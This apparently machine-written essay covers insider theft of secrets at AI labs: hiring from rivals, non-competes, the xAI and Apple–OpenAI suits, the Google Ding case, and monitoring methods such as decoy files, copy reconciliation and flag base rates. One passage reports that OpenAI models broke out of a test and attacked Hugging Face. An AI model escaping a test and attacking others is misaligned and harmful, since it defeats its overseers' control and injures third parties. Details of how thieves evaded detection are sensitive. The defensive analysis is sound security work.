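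Suppose a lab is interviewing a reinforcement learning researcher from a rival. The recruiter first tells her in writing, from a company account, not to bring or describe anything confidential. The interviewers then discuss her published work and give her a problem they wrote themselves. The law allows broader questions than these. In a June 2026 ruling quoted by The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, federal judge Rita Lin wrote that discussing past work in interviews is routine, and that treating it as solicitation would expose employers to liability whenever they asked about it. But an interviewer who keeps to the candidate's own reasoning has less to explain if a dispute follows.

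A researcher hired from a rival signs a statement with her offer that she will bring no files. If she finds some at home, she should ask a lawyer how to return them, since deleting them could look like destroying evidence. She gets a new laptop on her first day that can't connect to her personal storage. Her personal AI accounts are also a risk, because saved conversations may contain pieces of the rival's code.

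For the first few months after hiring someone from a rival, the lab should keep her off the project closest to her old one and name a lawyer she can ask about doubtful cases. The lawyer must not pass her questions on to the team. Her colleagues should keep dated notes of how they arrive at their methods, which would help show that they developed those methods independently.

What a new hire remembers from a rival is harder to manage than the files she might bring. She may know that an approach her new team is about to try failed at the rival after a month's work. That knowledge can itself be a trade secret, yet few people would stay silent while their colleagues wasted a month on the same approach. Assigning her to a different area at first avoids some of these situations. Published results also help, because she can cite them freely.

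If a rival's files turn up anyway, the lab should isolate them without reading or deleting them, and have its lawyers contact the owner. Taiwanese prosecutors took Tokyo Electron's cooperation into account when they proposed a fine over the TSMC secrets in its cloud storage, according to 聯合新聞網's January 2026 report *台積電洩密內鬼+1 明早移審智慧法院*. Uber handled a similar discovery badly. In 2016 it bought a self-driving truck company founded by the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski, even though investigators it had paid to examine him had found that he still had Google material. In 2018 Uber gave Google's sister company Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

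### Paid waiting in quantitative trading

Quantitative trading firms use computers to find and exploit patterns in prices. Like a lab's insights, their algorithms lose value as others discover them, so the firms try to delay employees who know them from joining rivals. During a paid notice period, often called garden leave, an employee stays on the payroll but does no work and can't start elsewhere. A non-compete is a promise not to work for rivals for some time after the job ends. Together, these contracts often keep a trader out of the market for a year, sometimes two, usually on base salary without a bonus.

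The same logic applies to AI research. Suppose a researcher's methods put her lab six months ahead of a rival that would steadily work them out on its own. The rival gains six months if she joins at once, but only two if she waits four months. A delay doesn't protect the lab against someone who leaves with a copy of the code.

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, left in June 2009 to help a startup build a high-frequency trading system. On his last day he sent more than 500,000 lines of Goldman's code to a server in Germany, then deleted his command history. Under the hourly limit that RAND gives as an example, sending that much code would take about 50 hours. In July he took some of the code to a meeting at the startup, and the FBI arrested him as he returned. He said he had wanted only the open-source parts.

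A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010, and he spent about a year in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2012, ruling that the code was neither stolen "goods" nor part of a product made for interstate commerce, as the two statutes then required. Congress amended the trade secret law that December, and it now covers such code more clearly. New York prosecutors charged him separately, and after several reversals the state's highest court upheld a conviction in 2018, nine years after the upload. Even with the clearer law, a lab can't expect a criminal case to move as fast as its research.

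In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, over an options strategy that had reportedly earned about $1 billion in 2023. There was no obvious theft of files, but Jane Street claimed that its profit from the strategy had halved after the traders left. The traders, who had reportedly signed no non-competes, replied that they were using general knowledge and experience. The parties settled that December on undisclosed terms, so no court decided who was right.

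Jane Street also lost some of its secrecy by suing. A lawyer revealed in court that the strategy involved India, and the press reports led India's market regulator to look into the firm's trading. In July 2025 the regulator accused Jane Street of manipulation, which the firm denies, and ordered it to set aside about $570 million. A lab that sues over a training method similarly risks revealing which method matters.

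### Non-competes and prosecution in chipmaking

Taiwan allows non-competes of up to two years for employees who had access to secrets, provided the employer pays them at least half their former wage during that time. TSMC had such an agreement with Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president who helped develop its most advanced processes and retired in July 2025 after 21 years. At his exit interview, TSMC's general counsel reminded him of the agreement and asked about his plans. He said he would join an academic institution, according to TSMC's account in Thubron's *TSMC sues former VP for allegedly taking trade secrets to Intel*, but he joined Intel in October.

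TSMC sued him that November, citing his employment contract, the non-compete and the Trade Secrets Act. It said there was a "high probability" that he would use or disclose its secrets, according to TRT World's *TSMC sues former executive over Intel move, cites trade-secret risks*. That prediction is a weaker claim than saying it had found its files at Intel. Prosecutors searched his homes and seized computers and USB drives, and a court approved the seizure of his shares and real estate, according to Thubron's *Former TSMC exec who left for Intel has homes raided, devices seized*. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees he saw no merit in the allegations.

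Investigators suspect that Lo copied a large amount of material on the 2-nanometer process before he retired, but in April 2026 聯合新聞網's *羅唯仁涉竊密 工研院院士資格被停* reported that they were still working out what he had taken. Lo had flown to the United States the previous October, and investigators were prepared to declare him wanted if he ignored a summons. In July 2026 ETtoday reported no indictment. The exit interview didn't stop Lo, but if TSMC's account is accurate, it produced a false answer that the company can use in court.

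A non-compete can also expire while the knowledge it protects is still valuable. Liang Mong-song, a research director at TSMC, left in 2009, taught at universities and joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete had ended. Samsung then moved ahead of TSMC in one generation of chips. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but he had already been there for four years.

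Enforcement of non-competes has also come late in South Korea. In February 2024 a court barred a former SK hynix researcher from working for the American memory maker Micron, when only about five months of his two-year non-compete remained. The stronger threat is prison, with a minimum sentence of three years for anyone who takes a "national core technology" for use abroad.

In 2016 a former Samsung manager named Kim joined CXMT, a new Chinese memory maker, and gave it details of Samsung's 18-nanometer memory process. Prosecutors said that he also recruited other engineers for CXMT and was paid a large sum in return. They charged him in January 2024, and a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in February 2025. The engineer accused of copying hundreds of steps into a notebook was part of the same investigation. CXMT was already mass-producing advanced memory by the time of the first trial,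 so a long sentence couldn't restore Samsung's lead, though it may deter other engineers.

Recruitment can be a method of theft. In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager who had allegedly planned to start a company in China that would hire TSMC's engineers. 聯合新聞網's *台積電前副理被中共吸收竊半導體機密 發展「藍海計畫」 起訴求刑7年* reports that he allegedly copied the 21 secrets to convince Chinese investors of his expertise. TSMC noticed and got the documents back.

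### The lawsuits in California

California voids almost all non-competes, and since 2024 it has done so even when an employee signed one in another state. Its courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the argument that someone in a similar new job cannot avoid using the old employer's secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and related analysis explain that an employer there must show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

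Elon Musk's xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account before leaving for OpenAI. On September 2 Judge Lin granted a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and passwords for an examination of up to 14 days. It also barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its material had been deleted. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order but did not rule that Li had stolen anything.

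Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's suit against him was still separate from its case against OpenAI in June 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

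The case against OpenAI has gone worse for xAI. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired eight of its engineers and executives as part of a scheme to get its secrets. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without permission to amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin did not decide whether anyone had taken code. She wrote in February that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June she found xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers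 knew he might have.

xAI's early success against Li had hurt its second case. OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the restraining order, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used its code there. For a lab that mainly wants to contain a leak, this is still a good bargain, because keeping the files out of a rival's hands is worth more than winning damages later.

A lab whose lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss will still struggle to prove that a rival used its trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden contrast this with a 2019 case over self-driving cars, in which a new company demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after an engineer left his old employer. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast, and the judge granted an injunction. Frontier labs often release new capabilities, so a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence. It is also hard to trace a particular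 ability of a finished model to one stolen file.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI concerns hardware, but it involves the same departure and intake procedures. Apple sued in July 2026, naming OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, both former Apple employees. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Vs Apple Explained*, Apple alleges that Liu kept an Apple laptop, exploited a network bug and downloaded files on unreleased products. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports that Apple also claims OpenAI asked candidates still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations and say that Apple monitored Liu's personal messages without authorization after he left.

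On November 27 OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of encouraging staff to use personal accounts for work and then blocking an orderly separation when they leave. It calls the result "a trap" that Apple can spring on a competitor, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI also claims that an employee who returned to Apple after six months sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* reports that Apple said in October it had investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information.

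No court has decided which side is telling the truth. Apple says a court has "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. Larson reports that OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily in October, after a judge indicated that he was likely to issue an order. The trial is due to begin on July 19, 2027. A lab can already keep work off personal accounts from an employee's first day, which would make both sides' accusations harder to bring.

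### What free movement is worth

Employers lose when staff leave, but others benefit. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used the repeal as a natural experiment and found in 2009 that inventors there became about 8 percent less likely to change employers than inventors in comparable states. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. They estimated in 2023 that a typical increase in the enforceability of non-competes led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years.

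However, Jessica Jeffers found that established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when non-competes became easier to enforce, presumably because they were surer of keeping their staff. But fewer new firms started up. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which labs publish or keep secret instead of patenting.

Economists count it as a benefit when a departing engineer helps a second company catch up. When the engineer leaves a frontier AI lab, however, spreading an insight may harm society if it makes dangerous models cheaper to build. Even then, non-competes are a blunt remedy because they hold back every researcher, including those who would carry safety methods to a rival. They also do little about a spy, who can pass on what she knows without changing jobs. The evidence therefore doesn't justify asking California to restore them for AI researchers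 generally. A narrow exception for the few people who hold the most dangerous secrets would be easier to defend.

### What a California lab can adopt

The best substitute for a non-compete is an offer of paid leave that the employee is free to refuse. She stays on the payroll for, say, four months with her access removed, and her duty of loyalty keeps her from working for a rival in the meantime. Doing this each year for 20 researchers with $1 million salaries would cost about $6.7 million annually, which is little for a large lab. Some will refuse because the rival offers more for an immediate start. Labs can't solve that by agreeing to make each other's recruits wait, because such an agreement would invite the kind of antitrust case that technology companies faced in 2010. Requiring long notice is riskier than offering leave, since a court could treat any penalty for leaving early as a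 disguised non-compete.

Labs have more freedom to use non-competes outside California. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used paid non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

Labs in California mostly rely on pay to keep staff. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Shares that vest over several years give people a reason to stay, but a weaker one once a rival offers to replace the unvested shares. A state law in force since January 2026 restricts contracts that make employees repay money when they leave, with an exception for some signing bonuses.

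Confidentiality agreements can also be too broad to enforce. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce one from the quantitative trading firm TGS because it defined confidential information so broadly that the former employee could hardly have worked in trading again. A lab whose agreements cover everything a researcher learned may be unable to enforce them, so they should name the protected projects, as the exit reminder does.

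| Measure | Can a California lab use it? | Effect on stolen files, including weights | Effect on remembered insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download review and early cuts in access | Yes | Strong, if the lab acts before the copy spreads | None |
| Intake rules for hires from rivals | Yes | Keeps a rival's files out | Weak |
| Non-compete | No | None | Would delay their use |
| Compulsory long notice | Doubtful | None | Would delay their use |
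| Voluntary paid leave | Yes | None | Delays their use by those who accept |
| Shares that vest over time | Yes | None | Postpones some departures |
| Restraining order | Yes, with evidence | Can secure copies that haven't spread | Can stop specific disclosures, but is hard to enforce |

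## Noticing theft: how insider cases come to light

A lab can sue a thief or call the FBI only after it learns of the theft. Google had cameras, badge records and software that monitored outgoing files, but it still took the company 19 months to discover that one of its engineers was stealing from it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the AI chips in its data centers, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted material from these documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did this from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. The files described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

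The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. The Wire China's account of the trial puts the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

A member of Google's security team testified that pasting the text removed details such as the author and the original folder, which Google's software relied on to flag files. The volume of activity also hid him. Google recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, according to The Wire China. Spending one minute on each would take 12,500 analysts working eight-hour days.

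In June 2022 a Beijing startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and he spent that winter in China helping it look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build computing clusters for AI. He did not tell Google about his work for either company. On November 24, 2023, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program, and advertised his experience with Google's system.

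Google first noticed Ding that December, when he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, so security staff suspected he was leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. On December 8, an investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding answered from a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. He said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

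Google had records that contradicted Ding's account. An intern had scanned Ding's badge at the office, at his request, on December 4 and 6, and again on December 8, the day of the call. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, but it missed this case. The company also had logs of the earlier uploads, but found them only after about December 29, when someone outside the company reported the Beijing presentation.

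By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Google suspended his access within an hour of the tip and referred the case to the FBI on January 5. Agents searched his home the next morning.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used the documents or passed them on. They also said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Such wide access makes theft harder to notice, because nobody has reason to question one more person opening the file.

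Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions on August 20. He found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but saw no sign that Ding had meant to give secrets to Chinese officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, Kikar HaShabbat reports.

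### Detection delays across industries

| Industry | Case | From first known act to discovery | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Leeson, Barings | 31 months | Colleagues, after he had fled |
| Banking | Kerviel, Société Générale | Up to 3 years | Staff who checked a trade with the supposed other side |
| Banking | Adoboli, UBS | About 3 years | An accountant, whose questions led him to confess |
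| Banking | Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | About a month | The bank's monitoring of outgoing data |
| Defense | Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | About 27 years | FBI agents investigating another engineer |
| Defense | Martin, several contractors | Nearly 20 years | The FBI, after odd Twitter messages |
| Defense | Snowden, NSA | 11 months | The public, when newspapers printed the files |
| Defense | Williams, L3Harris | About 2 years to the leak, 3 to the thief | The company noticed the leak; the FBI identified him |
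| Chips | The 2-nanometer case, TSMC | Up to 2 years | The company's monitoring of file access |
| AI | Ding, Google | 19 months | A tip from outside |
| AI | Li, xAI (alleged) | Weeks | The lab |
| AI | Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Up to a month | Staff checking a conference room |

Averaging these delays wouldn't show how long a typical theft goes unnoticed. The table leaves out thefts that nobody discovered and thefts that an employer caught within a day and settled quietly. Cases that courts, regulators or reporters described in detail are overrepresented. The delays in the AI cases look short partly because the industry is young. A theft that takes 20 years to surface can't yet have surfaced at a lab founded ten years ago.

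Still, outsiders exposed several of the thefts that employers had missed. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds in the fraud examiners' survey. A lab should publish a security contact that outsiders can use, because an investor who hears an engineer offer to rebuild the lab's system may be the first person to learn of a theft.

### Making a copy leave a trace

Banks learn of many thefts because other people keep records of the same money. A customer has a receipt, and the other side of a trade has its own books. A thief inside the bank can falsify the bank's entries but not theirs, so eventually the records don't match. When someone copies a lab's file, the original is still there, and nobody outside the lab keeps a matching record. A lab that wants a similar warning has to create records that a secret copy would contradict, or put something in the files that would reveal the copy.

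**Marked documents.** Marks can help trace a leak to its source, but only once the lab has found the stolen copy. Canary traps, the slightly different versions described earlier, need only a few changes of wording. If 13 sentences each have two equivalent wordings, there are 8,192 possible versions, enough to give each of 5,000 employees a different one. A leaked extract with only five of those sentences would narrow the source to about 156 people. Ding's pasting would have removed a label stored in the file's properties, but not the choice of words. An employee's name displayed faintly across the screen would show up in photographs like those in the TSMC case. None of these marks survives if the thief explains the idea in her own words. The lab can also mark each copy of the weights with tiny changes to the numbers, though compressing the copy may erase them.

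**Decoy files.** A decoy is a file that nobody needs for work, with a name that would tempt a thief, such as "training recipe for the next model". The lab gets an alarm whenever someone opens it. Two days after resigning, Ding tried to open internal documents, including some he had no permission to view, according to The Wire China. A decoy might have exposed him. It probably wouldn't have caught his earlier copying, if he took only documents he already used. Backup programs and search tools open everything, so the lab has to exempt them. If an AI agent opens a decoy, the lab should find out which instruction led it to do so. The lab should also keep decoys out of folders that researchers use every day, or someone may base an experiment on a false recipe.

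A lab can record the account, program, amount of data and destination for each read of the weights. Training runs and customer services read weights constantly, so software should compare each read with a list of approved programs and flag only the exceptions for a person to review. The full log is still worth keeping for later investigations. After Google received the tip about Ding, it used old logs to trace a year of uploads.

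**Reconciliation of copies.** A weekly reconciliation of the weights, of the kind described earlier, might produce this result:

| | Copies |
|---|---|
| Known copies last Monday | 40 |
| New copies with approval | + 6 |
| Recorded deletions | − 4 |
| Copies that should exist | 42 |
| Copies that a scan of the lab's systems finds | 43 |

The extra copy may be a backup that an engineer forgot to record, but somebody has to check. A scan for exact duplicates would miss a compressed copy, so the scan should also list any large file that nobody can explain.

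The scan won't find a copy on a thief's own drive, so the lab also has to compare outgoing data with approved exports. If the thief takes 10 gigabytes a day, a weekly check could reveal the unexplained traffic after at most 70 gigabytes have left, or 14 percent of the 500-gigabyte compressed model. The check would miss a thief who stayed within a quota the lab had approved.

### How many flags are right

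Monitoring software flags employees who behave suspiciously, such as by uploading an unusual number of files. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are thieves, and its software flags 80 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag four thieves and about 50 honest staff, so only about 7 percent of its flags will be correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate because honest staff outnumber thieves by about a thousand to one.

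These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many thieves work at a lab. The result also depends on the period the error rate covers. If the monitor flags 1 percent of honest staff each month, and the errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 570 of them at least once in a year. Even if it also caught all five thieves that year, fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be a thief.

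The lab could monitor only the 200 people with direct access to the weights. How much this helps depends on how many of the thieves are among them:

| Thieves among the 200 | Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of flags that are right | Thieves outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 | About 2 | 67% | 0 |
| Two | 1.6 on average | About 2 | 45% | 3 |
| As common as among other staff (0.2 on average) | 0.16 on average | About 2 | 7% | 4.8 on average |

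The first row assumes that every thief wants the weights and that nobody outside the group can reach them. The last row assumes that access has nothing to do with who steals, so narrowing the group reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make each flag more reliable. The first row is probably closer to the truth for theft of weights, because a thief needs access to them, but the last may be closer for theft of insights. Ding took documents about chips and software, so a monitor limited to people who handle weights could easily have left him out. A lab needs a separate, equally narrow group for each of its most valuable insights.

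### The first inquiry

In the 5,000-person example, a flag raises the chance that an employee is a thief from 0.1 percent to about 7 percent. That is enough to justify a day's work by an analyst, but not an accusation or a suspension. At one day each, the 54 inquiries would take one analyst about 11 weeks.

The analyst should begin with records the monitor didn't use. Suppose this second check clears 90 percent of the honest staff but only 20 percent of the thieves. About five honest people and three thieves remain, so the share of thieves rises to 39 percent. The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If the analyst only rereads the log that set off the alarm, an honest employee who looked suspicious the first time will look suspicious again.

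Fuller's interview was a poor second check because an honest employee and a thief would both have denied planning to leave, and both would probably have signed the statement. Google would have learned much more by comparing Ding's badge record with his laptop's location, or by searching his old uploads, provided the search went back far enough. By December 8 the main series of uploads had been over for seven months, so a search limited to the previous 90 days would have missed it.

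After checking the records, the analyst can ask the employee about the specific transfer as if sorting out an ordinary mistake, since she may have been sending herself a presentation before a flight. The analyst should then check her explanation. Meanwhile, the lab can hold the transfer and leave the rest of her access alone. If the flag concerns copying weights or disabling logs, the lab should also block her exports until the check is finished, because it could lose the whole model while it waits.

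A flag that turns out to be false should never affect her pay or promotion, and her manager doesn't need to know about it. The lab should write down why it closed the case and keep that note for a limited time, say two years, so that an analyst can read a second flag alongside the first. If the records contradict her answers, the lab should stop asking her questions and open a confidential inquiry with the two approvals described earlier.

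A resignation soon after a closed case should reopen it automatically. Ding gave notice 18 days after Fuller closed his.

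## Why these controls fit AI research cultures poorly

When a bank reopens a case, it can compare what a clerk did with what the clerk's job required. A lab often can't make that comparison, because a researcher may clean data one week and launch a training run the next, and other teams expect her to read their code. These habits come from universities, where machine learning researchers discussed their work openly. Labs have kept some of these habits to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

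### The Reuters account of OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters described what such openness had meant at OpenAI, in a report carried by NDTV and based mainly on five people familiar with the company's practices. Some employees had warned top executives and the board about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

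OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Employees also often modified the sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models, and nobody consistently checked those changes for security flaws.

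OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain model weights or critical model details, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe has since changed. But OpenAI doesn't dispute that the shared repository exists, only how much it reveals. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached the repository from there. Another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details, though Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account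 records.

### Ideas that cross teams

A shared repository lets a researcher find a method that another team has already tested, and chance conversations can do the same. According to Steven Levy's 2024 account in Wired, Noam Shazeer joined Google's transformer project after overhearing colleagues discuss it in a corridor. He rewrote much of the code and became one of the paper's eight authors. In a lab with strict compartments, he wouldn't have heard the conversation.

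At Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. They acknowledge that this is particularly hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

Compartments are hard to set while a team is still looking for a method, because nobody can list the people whose ideas will turn out to matter. In the earlier example of a divided training project, only four of 130 people needed the whole method, but that lab already knew which methods it wanted to combine.

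A lab could therefore let a fairly large group of vetted researchers talk freely about early ideas, and create a compartment once an idea proves valuable. By then perhaps 50 people will know the idea, but the lab can still protect the details that come later, such as the settings that make it work in a large model.

### Jobs that change every few weeks

Segregation of duties can apply to research, where jobs aren't fixed, because the rule only has to hold for each transaction. A researcher may approve a colleague's copy of a checkpoint on Monday and request her own on Thursday, as long as she never approves her own request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" access at the third level, which gives a person a powerful permission when a task requires it and removes it afterwards.

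Waiting for access approvals takes more time than the paperwork. Suppose 300 researchers each change projects every two months, which requires 1,800 access changes a year. At ten minutes each, approvals take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If researchers lose a day waiting for each approval, the lab loses 1,800 working days, about as many as eight people work in a year. The true loss is smaller because most researchers would find something else to do while they waited. Still, a lab that wants researchers to accept these controls should have approvers on duty who answer within minutes.

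### Fast hiring

Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security described OpenAI as a research lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace over four years" in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story carried by DT Next. If a lab doubles its staff every year, at least half of its employees have worked there for less than a year. Approvers don't know the people whose requests they read, monitoring software has little history to compare their activity with, and managers may not know what is normal either.

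Many recruits also come from abroad, and the dispute over Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 showed that the government can suddenly restrict their access.

Most hires can start at once if the lab postpones their access to weights and protected projects until vetting is complete. This doesn't work for a senior researcher recruited to lead a secret project, who needs access on the first day and may have other offers. The lab has to start vetting such candidates during negotiations and accept that it will sometimes lose them to rivals with less thorough vetting.

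### The price of slowing down

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense, according to Reuters. The New York Times reported that two employees told executives by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and recognized "a need to move faster" on security.

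In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said they would need to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can access. The report noted that these measures could slow model development.

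Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that it was an illusion to think America would keep its lead by skipping security to move faster, because others were stealing its work "on a routine basis". He gave no public evidence of how often this happened, but his reasoning applies to any lab with work worth stealing.

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that a theft wipes out the lead. The expected loss is 1.2 months a year. Controls that halve the chance reduce that loss by 0.6 months. If they slow research by 5 percent, the lab loses the same amount in slower progress and breaks even. With a lead of three months, it would break even at a 2.5 percent slowdown.

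By this measure, a lab that is level with its rivals would gain nothing from these controls, even if its models were dangerous. The calculation includes only the lab's competitive position, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A lab can therefore make a sensible commercial decision and still protect its weights far less than the public would want.

Labs do slow down when alarmed enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily slowed the growth of its models and paused some training for two weeks, as it announced that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. An insider who quietly copies a model may never cause that kind of alarm.

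### Where RAND's experts disagreed

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much these controls slow AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to impose little burden, the third to constrain work noticeably, and the fourth and fifth to change how a lab operates. The fifth level's rules allow no exceptions, even when critical systems are down.

The experts argued most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Supporters of strong security and those who emphasized its drawbacks generally agreed that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular organization. Experience also shaped opinions on physical security. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofed or shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence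 agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

More data would partly settle how much these controls hinder research. A lab can record how long people wait for access and how often they give up on an experiment. It would be harder to count the ideas lost because the controls kept researchers from meeting.

A badly run control can cost more than any of these experts feared. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, stopped nearly all work after two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student. Some work didn't resume for months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created barcodes for them. The Energy Department estimated that the shutdown cost as much as $370 million.

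### No examiner at the door

Banks adopted these controls partly because federal examiners test them, and a defense contractor that neglects its security can lose its classified work. But no American agency regularly inspects how a frontier lab divides authority over its model weights. Ordinary customers can't see a lab's internal controls, and they lose little if a rival copies the model.

The regulatory gap has narrowed. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, including from their own staff. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. But neither law requires specific measures such as dual control or mandatory leave, and a published policy doesn't show whether a lab follows it. Anne Neuberger, a former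 US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

A lab may fail to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even though it has a strong incentive to do so. Barings had a strong incentive to supervise Nick Leeson but failed to, and his unauthorized trading bankrupted the bank in 1995.

### Dissent and leaks

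Monitoring that uses anger as a warning sign can flag critics as possible thieves. Critics may also copy documents and contact outsiders, as thieves do, so an insider risk program can catch or frighten them, whether or not anyone intends it to.

OpenAI's exit terms tied departing employees' shares to a promise not to criticize the company, a clear case of silencing. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

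OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. When OpenAI dropped the terms, it also released most former employees from their promises. That June, current and former staff of leading labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept employees from telling the public about risks, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026).

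### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

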